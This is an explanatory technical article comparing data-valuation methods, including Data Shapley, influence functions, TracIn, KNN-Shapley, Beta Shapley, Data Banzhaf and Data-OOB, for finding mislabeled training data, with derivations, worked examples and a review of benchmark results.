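# Data Shapley and influence functions for finding bad training data

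## What do a Shapley value and an influence score measure?

Data valuation gives each example in a machine-learning training set a number for how much it helps or harms the resulting model. One of its main uses is finding bad data. Large training sets often come from the web or from cheap, hurried annotation, and some of their examples have wrong labels, damaged inputs or changes made by an attacker. Checking every example by hand takes too long, so a developer can score them all and inspect or delete only those that score worst.

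The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) counts the Shapley value and the influence function among the best-known scores of this kind. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, is a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. *Data Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) applied it to training points. Influence functions come from robust statistics, the study of how far a few odd observations can pull an estimate. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to modern machine learning. An influence function estimates the effect of removing one point from the full training set, while a Shapley value averages the effect of adding the point to training sets of every size.

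### Utility and leave-one-out

Let D be a training set of n points and S any subset of it. Train a model on S, then measure its performance, usually accuracy, on a validation set of held-out examples. The result is the utility of S, written U(S). For the empty subset, Kwon and Zou (2022), in *Beta Shapley*, use the performance of the best constant prediction, which is an accuracy of 0.5 when there are two equally common classes. The marginal contribution of point i to S is the change in utility when i joins:

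U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S)

A data value is a score for one training point, and a low or negative value marks a harmful point. The simplest data value is leave-one-out (LOO), which measures how much a point changes the model's performance when added to all the other training data. If a model reaches 90% accuracy with the point and 91% without it, the point's LOO value is −0.01. Scoring all n training points this way takes n + 1 training runs. The scores are also noisy. Hammoudeh and Lowd explain that two runs on identical data can produce noticeably different models, and that variation can hide the effect of a single point.

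A point's Shapley value depends on the learning algorithm, the performance measure and the rest of the training data, as Ghorbani and Zou stress in *What is your data worth?* (2019), a preprint of the Data Shapley paper. One of their experiments also shows that a harmful source of data need not contain errors. They valued 22 British health centres by how much each one's patient records helped a model predict colon cancer, and Nottingham's value was clearly negative. They suspect that its population is unusual. Age was the strongest predictor of the disease in the data as a whole, but healthy and diagnosed patients in Nottingham did not differ significantly in age.

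### Deriving the influence function

An influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect from a single trained model. The method needs a measure that changes smoothly with the model's parameters, so it replaces accuracy with the loss, a penalty that grows as predictions get worse. L(z, θ) is the loss on point z of a model with parameters θ, and R(θ) is the average loss over the n training points. Training finds the parameters θ* that minimize R.

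Now give one training point z a little extra weight ε. Training on the reweighted data minimizes

R(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

and the best parameters move from θ* to θ* + Δ. Removing z altogether corresponds to ε = −1/n, because z had a weight of 1/n in the average to begin with.

To find Δ, use the fact that the gradient, the vector of slopes along each parameter, is zero at a minimum. At the new minimum this means

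∇R(θ* + Δ) + ε ∇L(z, θ* + Δ) = 0

For a small move, ∇R(θ* + Δ) is close to ∇R(θ*) + HΔ, and ∇R(θ*) is zero because θ* minimized R. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R, which describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. Dropping the terms smaller than ε leaves HΔ + ε ∇L(z, θ*) ≈ 0, and so

Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

What remains is the effect on the validation loss, L_val. By the chain rule it changes by about ∇L_val(θ*)ᵀ Δ. Setting ε to −1/n gives

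predicted rise in validation loss after removing z = (1/n) ∇L_val(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

A positive result means that removing z raises the loss, so z was helping. A negative result means z was harmful. Leave-one-out uses the same sign convention. Koh and Liang instead report the effect of adding weight to z, which reverses the sign, so a positive score means the point is harmful. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) explains this convention.

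Koh and Liang liken the inverse Hessian in this formula to the resistance of the other training points. Where the training loss is nearly flat, that resistance is weak, so removing z shifts the parameters a long way. They tested the Hessian's importance on a simple classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the Hessian, every training 7 appeared helpful for recognizing a test image of a 7, and every training 1 appeared harmful. The full formula identified many 7s as harmful because they differed greatly from the test image in the features the model uses.

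A network with p parameters has a p × p Hessian, which is too large to invert directly when p is in the millions. Koh and Liang therefore approximate the vector H⁻¹ ∇L_val(θ*) once. Scoring each training point then requires only its own gradient and a dot product with that vector.

### How good is the approximation?

A toy example shows where the error comes from. A single number θ is fit to five training measurements, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, with the loss ½(θ − z)². The fitted θ is the mean, 2, and the Hessian is 1. The validation set is one measurement of 1. The validation gradient is 2 − 1 = 1 and the gradient on the outlier is 2 − 6 = −4, so the formula predicts that removing the outlier changes the validation loss by (1/5) × 1 × (−4) = −0.8. Refitting without the outlier moves θ to 1, and the validation loss falls from 0.5 to 0, a change of −0.5. The prediction has the right sign but implies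 a loss below zero, because the formula assumes a small change and the outlier is one fifth of the data.

The derivation also assumes a smooth loss and a fitted optimum. Koh and Liang found that the formula greatly overestimated the effect of removing points from a support vector machine, a classifier whose loss has a sharp corner. After they rounded the corner slightly, predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.95. The second assumption causes more trouble in deep learning, where developers rarely train until the loss stops falling. The Hessian may then have negative curvature in some directions, and *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) notes that it may have no inverse.

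The usual fix is damping, which adds a small constant to the diagonal of the Hessian so that an inverse exists. With damping, Koh and Liang's predictions for a small, unconverged image network correlated at 0.86 with the measured changes across the 100 most influential points. That is encouraging, but they retrained from the already trained parameters, which is an easier target than training from scratch. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that such fixes shift the estimate away from the leave-one-out effect. A newer method, MAGIC, avoids the closed formula. According to *MathaMAGICal* (2026), it computes the derivative exactly by differentiating through the training process.

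Scores can disagree even when they are computed accurately. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a simple classifier of clothing images that has a single best fit, so they could compute effects accurately. They got different rankings of the training data when they measured the effect of removing a point and the effect of changing its weight. The rankings also differed between effects on the loss and effects on the hard margin, which is the gap between the model's score for the right class and its highest score for a wrong one. A point can change the validation loss without changing any predicted label, so an influence score computed on the loss may not rank points as leave-one-out accuracy would.

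### Self-influence and TracIn

The formula so far gives validation influence, the effect of a training point on held-out examples. Put the training point itself in place of the validation set and the result is self-influence:

(1/n) ∇L(z, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

Self-influence estimates how much the loss on a training point z would rise if the model had never trained on z. A mislabeled point tends to score high, because the rest of the data suggests a different label and the model can fit the wrong label only by learning it from that point. In the toy calculation, the outlier has a self-influence of 3.2, compared with 0.2 for each of the other measurements.

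Suspect examples have the most negative validation influence and the highest self-influence. Self-influence needs no validation set, which is why Koh and Liang used it to look for mislabeled emails. When the Hessian meets the assumptions above, self-influence is never negative, and a correct but unusual example can score as high as a wrong one, so the score cannot distinguish harmful examples from rare ones. Hammoudeh and Lowd treat it as a measure of memorization.

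*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduces TracIn, which drops the Hessian and uses checkpoints, copies of the parameters saved during training. For each checkpoint, TracIn multiplies the learning rate by the dot product of the gradients on the training point and the validation point. It then sums these products to estimate how much training on that point lowered the validation loss over the whole run. Using the same point as both the training point and the validation point gives a self-influence score.

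### The Shapley value and its axioms

Leave-one-out and the influence function both concern the full training set. The Shapley value of point i uses every subset that lacks i:

φᵢ = (1/n) × the sum, over all subsets S of D without i, of [U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S)] / C(n−1, |S|)

|S| is the number of points in S, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. Dividing by C(n−1, |S|) averages the marginal contributions within each size, and the factor 1/n averages over the n possible sizes, from the empty set to all the other points. Leave-one-out is the last of those n averages. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019) gives an equivalent description in which the data owners arrive in random order and each receives the marginal contribution of their data to what has already arrived. The number of subsets doubles with every added point, so practical methods estimate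 the sum.

Four axioms together single out this formula:

- **Null player:** a point that never changes the utility of any subset gets a value of zero.
- **Symmetry:** two points that make the same marginal contribution to every subset get the same value.
- **Additivity:** if the utility is the sum of two utilities, each point's value is the sum of its values under the two.
- **Efficiency:** the values of all the points add up to the total gain, U(D) − U(∅).

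These axioms are rules for fair payment. Ghorbani and Zou start from the suggestion that patients and consumers should be compensated for the data they generate, and ask what an equitable share would be. Under the axioms, people whose data is useless receive nothing, people who contribute equally receive equal pay, someone whose data is used for two tasks is paid for both, and the contributors receive the whole gain. Ghorbani and Zou do not propose paying people exactly these amounts, because the calculation leaves out privacy and personal attachment.

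Efficiency matters much less when the aim is to find errors. In their preprint, Ghorbani and Zou list only the first three axioms, and wrongly state that these determine the formula up to a constant multiple and that leave-one-out does not satisfy them. Leave-one-out satisfies all three, and Kwon and Zou later showed that so does a whole family of weighted averages, the semivalues. The Shapley value is the only member of that family that also satisfies efficiency. But finding bad labels requires only the order of the scores, and Kwon and Zou observe that multiplying every value by the same positive number breaks efficiency without changing the order. The axioms therefore don't guarantee that Shapley values find errors better than other scores do, so this has to be tested by experiment.

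### A three-point example

A constructed example shows the difference between the scores. A training set has three points, of which a and b are identical and clean, and c is mislabeled. The model's accuracy is 0.5 with no training data and 0.9 after training on a, b or both. Training on c alone gives 0.3, training on c and one clean point gives 0.6, and training on all three gives 0.9.

| Marginal contribution | a | b | c |
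|---|---|---|---|
| To the empty set | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| To one other point, on average | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.3 |
| To both other points (leave-one-out) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Shapley value (mean of the three rows) | 0.283 | 0.283 | −0.167 |

Leave-one-out gives c a value of 0 because the two clean points together cancel its effect. Its Shapley value is negative because it also counts the smaller subsets, where c does harm. The three Shapley values sum to 0.4, the total gain from 0.5 to 0.9, as the efficiency property requires, while the leave-one-out values sum to 0.6.

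Leave-one-out still ranks c last here, but a value of 0 is ambiguous. If we remove c, so that the training set is just a and b, each clean point now has a leave-one-out value of 0 as well, because deleting it leaves its copy in place. Their Shapley values are 0.2 each. Garima and colleagues raise this objection against influence functions, which have the same problem because they estimate the leave-one-out effect. Deleting one of several copies is likely to change nothing, even when the copies together matter a great deal.

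## How are Shapley values computed, and what do the successors change?

Computing exact Shapley values for 20 training points requires training about a million models, one for each subset, and for 100 points it requires more than 10³⁰. Practical methods therefore either estimate the average from a sample or change what they average.

### Truncated Monte Carlo and Gradient Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou take the sampling route. Their Truncated Monte Carlo method uses the random-order description of the Shapley value:

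1. Put the training points in a random order.
2. Add them one at a time, retraining the model and measuring its validation performance after each addition.
3. Record each change in performance as one sample of the new point's marginal contribution.
4. Once performance comes within a set tolerance of U(D), stop training and record a zero for every remaining point in that order.
5. Repeat with new random orders until each point's average settles.

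The tolerance reflects noise in the validation score. Ghorbani and Zou estimate this noise by scoring one model on many resampled versions of the validation set. For a model with 90% accuracy on 1,000 validation examples, the score typically varies by about one percentage point. Late in an order, one extra training point usually changes accuracy by much less than that, so stopping early loses little. On synthetic datasets of 4 to 14 points, which are small enough to compute Shapley values exactly, the estimates had a correlation of 0.984 to 0.995 with the exact values. On datasets of up to 1,000 points, values computed from only the first quarter of each order had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with values from complete orders.

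The number of orders is a bigger problem. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, quote a bound from earlier work. To bring every estimate within ε of the true value with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to sample

r²/(2ε²) × ln(2n/δ)

orders, where r is the width of the range of possible marginal contributions. Take 1,000 points, contributions between −0.1 and 0.1, and an error of at most 0.01 with 95% probability. The bound then asks for about 2,100 orders, or 2.1 million training runs without truncation. Even that precision would be too coarse for ranking, because 1,000 points that share a gain of 0.4 have an average value of only 0.0004. The bound is pessimistic, and Ghorbani and Zou simply continue until the averages look stable. Still, their experiments with flipped labels used only 1,000 to 3,000 training points.

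Gradient Shapley reduces the computation needed for each order. It starts from random parameters and goes through the order once, taking one gradient step on each point and recording how that step changes validation performance. Each order then requires one pass through the data and n validation checks, instead of up to n separate training runs. The resulting scores are rougher estimates. On synthetic data, they correlated with the Truncated Monte Carlo values at 0.90 to 0.97 for logistic regression and 0.7 to 0.88 for a neural network. On two image datasets with flipped labels, the correlations were only 0.57 and 0.62, although Ghorbani and Zou report that Gradient Shapley still found the flipped labels about as well as Truncated Monte Carlo did.

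Influence functions require far less computation than either method because they need only one trained model. Going through 100 random orders of 1,000 points, and stopping each after a quarter of the points, takes 25,000 training runs, each on at most 250 points. But Garima and colleagues found that the full Hessian required too much computation for a 56-layer image classifier, so they applied influence functions to the last layer only. Their method, TracIn, needs one gradient per training point at each checkpoint.

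### KNN-Shapley

Exact Shapley values take little computation for a K-nearest-neighbor (KNN) classifier. Its training consists only of storing the data, and it labels a new example according to the K training points closest to it. Jia and colleagues derived an exact recursion for its Shapley values, known as KNN-Shapley.

Take one validation example and number the training points from the nearest, 1, to the farthest, n. Let mᵢ be 1 if point i has the same label as the validation example and 0 if it does not. The utility of a subset is the number of matching labels among its K nearest points, divided by K. When n is at least K, the values follow from the farthest point inwards:

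φₙ = mₙ / n

φᵢ = φᵢ₊₁ + [(mᵢ − mᵢ₊₁) / K] × [min(K, i) / i]

The recursion works because points i and i + 1 are almost interchangeable. Swapping one for the other changes the utility only if their labels differ and the subset contains fewer than K nearer points. In a random order, point i is equally likely to take any of the i positions among itself and the i − 1 nearer points, so the probability that fewer than K nearer points come before it is min(K, i)/i.

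Suppose there are four training points, K is 1, and only points 2 and 3 have labels that match the test point's. Point 4 gets 0/4 = 0. Point 3 gets 0 + 1 × 1/3 = 1/3. Point 2 also gets 1/3 because it has the same label as point 3. Point 1 gets 1/3 − 1 = −2/3.

| Point, nearest first | Label matches? | Shapley value | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | −2/3 | −1 |
| 2 | yes | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | yes | 1/3 | 0 |
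| 4 | no | 0 | 0 |

Removing point 1 corrects the prediction, but removing any other point leaves the nearest neighbor in place. For any K, the leave-one-out value is zero for every point outside the K nearest. The Shapley value also credits points 2 and 3 for the subsets in which point 1 is missing and one of them decides the prediction. A mismatch alone does not show that a label is wrong, since the point may belong to another class. The method therefore averages each point's values over all the validation examples.

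The slowest step is sorting the training points by distance, which takes on the order of n log n steps per validation example. Jia and colleagues ran their algorithms on up to 10 million points, and the exact one was up to a thousand times faster than Monte Carlo sampling. This speed depends on giving every neighbor an equal vote. If closer neighbors count for more, their exact method takes on the order of nᴷ steps.

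In *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"*, Wang and Jia (2023) corrected the utility for small subsets. The original utility divides by K even when a subset has fewer than K points. With K = 5, a single stored point whose label matches the test point's has a utility of 0.2, although the classifier would be certain of the correct answer. The corrected "soft-label" version divides by the number of neighbors available and gives the empty set the accuracy of a random guess. The running time is still n log n, and the corrected version identified mislabeled points more accurately on most of Wang and Jia's datasets. In the four-point example with two classes, the correction lowers every value by 1/8, so the value of the farthest point, whose label does not match, falls from zero to −1/8.

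To clean data for a neural network this way, a developer has to use KNN in place of the network, which may give the data different values. Ghorbani and Zou computed values for the 22 British health centres with several models, across ten cancer prediction tasks. The rank correlation between the values from logistic regression and those from KNN averaged only 0.32, and for one cancer it was −0.17.

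### One formula for the family

Beta Shapley and Data Banzhaf keep the marginal contributions but change their weights. Include each of the other training points in S independently with probability t, and take the expected marginal contribution of point i:

vᵢ(t) = E[U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S)]

A small t produces small training sets and a large t produces nearly complete ones. The data value is the average of vᵢ(t) over t, with weights p(t):

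φᵢ = ∫₀¹ vᵢ(t) p(t) dt

In *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values*, Li and Yu (2023) write every semivalue in this form. The Shapley value weights all t equally. The Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting power, uses only t = 1/2, so every subset has the same weight. Leave-one-out, which influence functions approximate, uses only t = 1. Beta(16,1), one version of Beta Shapley, weights each t in proportion to (1 − t)¹⁵, which gives an average t of 1/17.

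In the earlier three-point example, with two clean copies a and b and a mislabeled point c, the expected marginal contribution of c is −0.2(1 − t)² − 0.6t(1 − t). The four sets of weights give these values:

| Score | Weight on t | a and b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Shapley | all t equally | 0.283 | −0.167 |
| Data Banzhaf | t = 1/2 | 0.25 | −0.2 |
| Leave-one-out | t = 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Beta(16,1) | mostly small t | 0.373 | about −0.209 |

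All four scores rank c last. The Banzhaf values add up to 0.3 instead of the total gain of 0.4, so they don't satisfy efficiency.

The differences between the weights matter more in large datasets. With 1,001 points, nearly all the subsets used to compute a Banzhaf value contain between 450 and 550 of the other 1,000, so the score measures a point's effect on models trained on about half the data. Truncated Monte Carlo also departs from equal weights because it sets contributions to large subsets to zero. Li and Yu note that if it truncated every ordering at the same position, it would in effect compute a different weighted average.

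### Beta Shapley: the signal fades in large subsets

Kwon and Zou favor small subsets because one point has little effect on a model that already has plenty of data. They show that, under mild conditions and with a log-likelihood as the utility, a marginal contribution shrinks roughly as the inverse square of the subset's size. The difference between a clean point's contribution and a mislabeled point's also shrinks, so random variation can hide it.

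"Beta Shapley" compared the marginal contributions of clean and mislabeled points in datasets of 200 points with 10% of the labels flipped. In small subsets, the clean points had clearly higher marginal contributions. In subsets of more than about 150 points, the confidence bands of the two groups overlapped on all four datasets plotted. The Shapley value gives those large subsets a quarter of its total weight. Under Beta(16,1) weighting, a typical subset has about 12 points.

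Kwon and Zou also derive the variance of the average marginal contribution at each subset size, but their theorem covers only sizes well below the square root of n. The argument against large subsets therefore depends mainly on the experiments. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, could not apply Beta Shapley to their datasets of 1,000 or more points because the calculation became numerically unstable.

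### Data Banzhaf: noise from training itself

Wang and Jia measured how much the randomness of neural-network training affects the scores, using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They repeated the valuation five times, changing only the random seeds used in training. The average rank correlation between runs was about 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for the Shapley value and 0.856 for the Banzhaf value. With leave-one-out or the Shapley value, the score ranges for mislabeled and clean images overlapped heavily, so a single run could not reliably separate them. Rankings this unstable are of little use for finding bad data, though the Banzhaf value's stability does not prove that its ranking is correct.

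Their explanation uses a quantity called the safety margin. Suppose that, at every subset size, adding point i gives on average at least τ more utility than adding point j. The safety margin is the smallest total error in the utilities that could erase or reverse the ranking of some such pair. The total error is the square root of the sum of squared errors over all 2ⁿ subsets. Wang and Jia prove that the margins are:

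- **Leave-one-out:** τ
- **Shapley value:** roughly τ(n − 1)/√2 for large n
- **Banzhaf value:** τ × 2^(n/2 − 1), the largest of any semivalue

For 20 points, these come to τ for leave-one-out, about 13τ for the Shapley value and 512τ for the Banzhaf value. Errors matter most on the subsets with the most weight. Leave-one-out ranks two points by comparing just two trained models, so a small error in either can reverse the order. The Shapley value puts a lot of weight on each of the few very small and very large subsets. The Banzhaf value weights all subsets equally, so an error on one matters no more than the same error on another.

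The exponential growth is less dramatic than it looks, because the total error also grows with the number of subsets. Twenty points have about a million subsets, and a typical error of e in each gives a total error of 1,024e, so a margin of 512τ corresponds to a typical error of τ/2 per subset.

The Banzhaf value also takes less computation to estimate. The estimator draws random subsets, including each point with probability 1/2, and trains one model on each subset. The estimated value of point i is the average utility of the subsets that contain i minus the average utility of those that do not. Every trained model helps estimate the value of every point, whereas simple Monte Carlo sampling uses each pair of models for only one point. For a given maximum error, this reduces the required number of training runs by a factor of about n. Wang and Jia state that no other semivalue allows this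 kind of estimate, but Li and Yu showed that it also works for a fixed inclusion probability t other than 1/2. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) is about reducing the computation for KNN classifiers.

Wang and Jia acknowledge that the safety margin is a worst-case guarantee. It covers any pattern of errors, even one chosen by an adversary, while real training noise has a structure. It also assumes a gap of at least τ at every subset size. Kwon and Zou found evidence that the gap nearly vanishes in large subsets, so τ may be tiny. The margin also doesn't reflect the benefit Beta Shapley gets from concentrating on the sizes where the gap is wide.

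Li and Yu modeled the structure of the noise with a few parameters and proved that the most robust semivalue always uses a single t, known as a weighted Banzhaf value. The best t depends on the noise:

t = (σ₁₁ − σ₁₂) / (σ₁₁ + σ₂₂ − 2σ₁₂)

In Li and Yu's noise model, each point multiplies the variance of a subset's utility by σ₂₂ if the subset includes it and by σ₁₁ if not, and σ₁₂ is the covariance between the two cases. When σ₁₁ and σ₂₂ are equal, the best t is 1/2, which gives the ordinary Banzhaf value. When larger subsets give noisier results, the best t is lower. Li and Yu call the model simplistic, but their experiments agree with its main implication. No semivalue was best on every dataset, either at keeping a stable ranking or at finding wrong labels.

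### Shapley values from one training run

All the methods so far need many trained models or a simpler substitute. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, avoid both by redefining the utility. In their method, In-Run Data Shapley, each gradient step has its own utility. For any subset S of the current batch, it is the fall in validation loss if the step used only the points in S. Because Shapley values are additive, a point's total value is the sum of its values over all steps. Every step starts from parameters that the full training data has already shaped, so this utility does not describe a model trained from scratch on S.

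For a small step, a first-order approximation makes the utility a plain sum over the points in S. The value of a training point z is then

the sum, over the steps whose batch contains z, of ηₜ ∇L_val(θₜ)ᵀ ∇L(z, θₜ)

where ηₜ is the learning rate and θₜ are the parameters before the step. Wang and colleagues define the utility as the change in loss, so their formula has the opposite sign. This is the same sum of gradient products that Garima and colleagues call TracIn, apart from how the two papers treat the batch size. Wang and colleagues call it "TracIN-Ideal", but Garima and colleagues use that name for the exact fall in loss at each step, which the gradient product only approximates. The practical version of TracIn computes the products only at saved checkpoints, while In-Run Data Shapley computes them at every step.

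The Shapley label adds little to the first-order score. When the utility is a plain sum, a point makes the same marginal contribution to every subset, so leave-one-out and the Banzhaf value would give the same score. The second-order version subtracts a term for the interaction between z and the rest of its batch:

(ηₜ²/2) ∇L(z, θₜ)ᵀ H_val (sum of the gradients of all points in the batch)

H_val is the Hessian of the validation loss. If a batch contains several copies of z, this term is large and each copy receives less value.

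Wang and colleagues avoid computing a separate gradient for every example, which would slow training severely. In a linear layer, the dot product of two examples' gradients equals the dot product of their inputs times the dot product of their output gradients. Ordinary training already produces the inputs and output gradients, so they can compute all the products in a batch without storing a gradient for each example. The first-order score adds almost nothing to training time, and the second-order score roughly doubles it.

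Wang and colleagues tested the method on GPT2-small, the smallest version of a 2019 language model, with training text from the Pile, a large public collection. A full training run took about four days on a single graphics processor. In an experiment with about 10 billion tokens of text, around 16% of the training texts had negative second-order values. A new model trained without these texts reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer training steps. Some of the removed texts may have just differed from the validation data, but many were of low quality. Filtering by influence functions also helped, though slightly less.

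That scale is far beyond what repeated retraining allows, but small next to current language models. The efficient calculation also applies only to plain stochastic gradient descent, so the scores are a further approximation for models trained with Adam, a more common optimizer for language models. The validation set must also be available before training starts. If it isn't, Wang and colleagues suggest approximating the scores from saved checkpoints, as the practical version of TracIn does.

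## Which scores find mislabeled points best?

To compare these scores, researchers need training data with known errors, which they usually create themselves. They take a dataset with mostly correct labels, flip the labels of a random 5 to 20% of the training points, and score every point. Then they check the points from most to least suspect and count how many flipped labels they find.

Some studies plot the share of flipped labels found against the share of points inspected. Others flag a set of points and report its F1-score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged points that are mislabeled) and recall (the share of mislabeled points that are flagged). Suppose 100 of 1,000 points have flipped labels, and a method flags 200 points, including 80 of the flipped ones. Its precision is 0.4, its recall is 0.8 and its F1-score is about 0.53.

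F1-scores from different studies are hard to compare because each study has its own rule for flagging points. Wang and Jia flip 10% of the labels and flag the 10% of points with the lowest scores, so random scores would give an F1-score of about 0.10. *OpenDataVal* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of eleven valuation methods, splits the scores into two clusters and flags the whole lower cluster. With random scores, this rule flags about half the points, which gives an F1-score of about 0.29 when 20% of the labels are wrong. Kwon and Zou also use two clusters but flag only the points below the center of the lower one. The order of the methods within a study is more informative than their F1-scores.

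### Shapley values against leave-one-out

Ghorbani and Zou ran three label-flipping tests. The first used a naive Bayes spam filter with 3,000 training emails, 600 of them with flipped labels. The second used logistic regression on 1,000 flower images in five classes, and the third used a small neural network to distinguish T-shirts and tops from shirts in 1,000 Fashion-MNIST images. Each image dataset had 100 flipped labels. In all three tests, checking points in order from lowest to highest Shapley value found the flipped labels with the fewest checks. Leave-one-out did reasonably well on the flowers, but on the other two datasets it was about as good as checking points at random.

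Ghorbani and Zou did not include a gradient-based influence score in these tests, and much of the later evidence also leaves it out. Leave-one-out is also easy to beat. With 1,000 validation examples, accuracy changes only in steps of 0.1 percentage points, so removing one training point often changes nothing, and many points tie at zero. Influence functions avoid these ties because they use the loss, so poor results for leave-one-out accuracy are weak evidence against influence functions.

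### Do the new weights help?

Kwon and Zou compared eight scores on 15 datasets, using logistic regression, 10% flipped labels and 50 repetitions. Wang and Jia ran a similar test on 13 datasets with neural networks, whose training adds noise to the utility. They could not compute Beta Shapley for the four largest datasets, so the right-hand column shows their average results over the other nine.

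| Score | Kwon and Zou, logistic regression | Wang and Jia, neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(16,1) | 0.458 | 0.376 |
| Beta(4,1) | 0.451 | 0.424 |
| Data Shapley | 0.411 | 0.443 |
| KNN-Shapley | 0.409 | not tested |
| Data Banzhaf | not tested | 0.389 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.178 | 0.115 |

Kwon and Zou's results fit their argument that small subsets provide most of the useful signal. Even a crude score, a point's average marginal contribution to a single other point, averaged 0.442 and beat Data Shapley. Beta(1,16), which favors large subsets, averaged 0.228. KNN-Shapley almost matched Data Shapley with far less computation and was the best method on two of the 15 datasets.

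With neural networks, Data Shapley has the highest average over the 13 datasets, slightly ahead of Data Banzhaf at 0.35 to 0.33, and Beta(16,1) falls behind. Data Banzhaf leads on six datasets, more than any other method, and Wang and Jia describe its overall performance as the best. But Data Shapley does much better on some of the others, with 0.57 against 0.36 on Wind and 0.65 against 0.47 on Fraud, so Data Banzhaf's stable ranking doesn't always find the most errors. Data Banzhaf beats Data Shapley on all four of the largest datasets, averaging 0.19 against 0.13. Its estimator needs fewer training runs, which probably matters more as the number of points grows.

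Human annotators tend to confuse similar classes, so random flips only approximate their mistakes. Kwon and Zou therefore also looked for real errors in the test images of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Curtis Northcutt and colleagues had estimated that 5.85% of these images have wrong labels. On the ten most easily confused pairs of classes, Beta(16,1) did best, but its average F1-score was only 0.225. Beta(16,1) also reached only 0.272 with random flips on CIFAR-10, so the photographs themselves may be part of the difficulty.

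Northcutt and colleagues also built a dedicated label-error detector that uses a model's uncertainty about each label. Kwon and Zou report that it averaged 0.42 on their 15 datasets with flipped labels, below Beta(16,1) and Beta(4,1) but slightly above Data Shapley. On the three CIFAR-100 pairs with the most real errors, the detector scored 0.273 and Beta(16,1) scored 0.307. For someone who only wants to find wrong labels, data values are at best slightly better than a dedicated detector.

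### OpenDataVal and Data-OOB

Jiang and colleagues tested more methods than either of those studies. They used 1,000 training points, 100 validation points and logistic regression, flipped 5, 10, 15 or 20% of the labels, and repeated each experiment 50 times. Data-OOB, which does not use marginal contributions, was clearly the best at finding mislabeled points.

Data-OOB ("out-of-bag") trains many models, each on n points drawn at random with replacement from the n training points. Each draw leaves out about 37% of the points. A point's value is the share of the models trained without it that predict its given label. If 370 of 1,000 models were trained without a certain image, and 37 of those predict its given label, its value is 0.1, which suggests that the label is wrong. Data-OOB needs no validation set, and each model helps to score hundreds of points.

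When 20% of the labels in MiniBooNE, a particle-physics dataset, were flipped, Data-OOB had the highest F1-score, 0.65, followed by KNN-Shapley with 0.53. Random scores had an F1-score of 0.29. Data Shapley and Beta Shapley also found flipped labels reasonably well across the datasets, while leave-one-out, Data Banzhaf and a method listed as "InfluenceFunction" were close to random. Data-OOB also scored much higher than the other methods when Jiang and colleagues replaced logistic regression with decision trees or support vector machines. Kwon and Zou, who invented Data-OOB, are co-authors of the benchmark, so a replication by another group would be useful.

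The benchmark never used the gradient formula, so its result for "InfluenceFunction" does not count against that formula. The main text lists the method as gradient-based, but the appendix defines it as an estimate by Vitaly Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang that uses no gradients. That estimate works almost exactly like the Data Banzhaf estimator, except that its random subsets contain 70% of the data instead of about half, so their similar performance is unsurprising.

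Jiang and colleagues also trained only 1,000 models for each of the two methods, so a Data Banzhaf score is the difference between two averages, each over about 500 models. If accuracy varies by two percentage points from one subset to the next, that difference has a standard error of about 0.13 percentage points. One point among 1,000 probably changes accuracy by less than that. Data Shapley used at least 300 random orders of the 1,000 points, and each order can take hundreds of training runs unless truncation stops it early. The benchmark therefore shows that Data Banzhaf is weak with 1,000 models, but not how it compares with Data Shapley when both use the same amount of computation.

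The ranking also depends on the kind of error. When Jiang and colleagues added random noise to the inputs but not the labels, the best method was usually LAVA, which measures how each training point affects the distance between the training and validation data. LAVA was no better than random at finding flipped labels.

### Evidence for gradient-based influence

*A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides, 2025) compared four versions of the influence score, all computed with TracIn, on three image datasets and three tabular ones. Self-influence was the best of the four at finding labels flipped uniformly at random, and it was effective once more than 10% of the labels were wrong.

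A mislabeled point may raise the loss on some validation examples and lower it on others, so its effects can cancel when they are added up to get validation influence. Self-influence avoids this problem. Averaging the absolute values of the effects also prevents cancellation, but then a very helpful point looks the same as a very harmful one. None of the four versions could find anomalies, such as images of handwritten digits mixed into a set of clothing images.

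Validation influence can still work very well when all the errors are of one kind. In *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) trained a small network to tell handwritten 4s from 9s after relabeling 20% of the training 9s as 4s. They kept only the diagonal of the Hessian and averaged each training image's influence over the test images the network got wrong. At one cutoff, the method flagged almost 90% of the relabeled images and only 0.40% of the others. With about 1,190 wrong labels among 11,791 training images, this gives an F1-score of about 0.93.

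No Shapley method in the studies above comes close to that number, but this task was much easier. Handwritten digits are simple images, and every wrong label was a 9 marked as a 4. The test images that the network got wrong were probably mostly 9s that it classified as 4s, which makes the relabeled 9s easy to find from those images' influence scores. Choosing a good cutoff would also be harder for a developer who does not know which labels are wrong.

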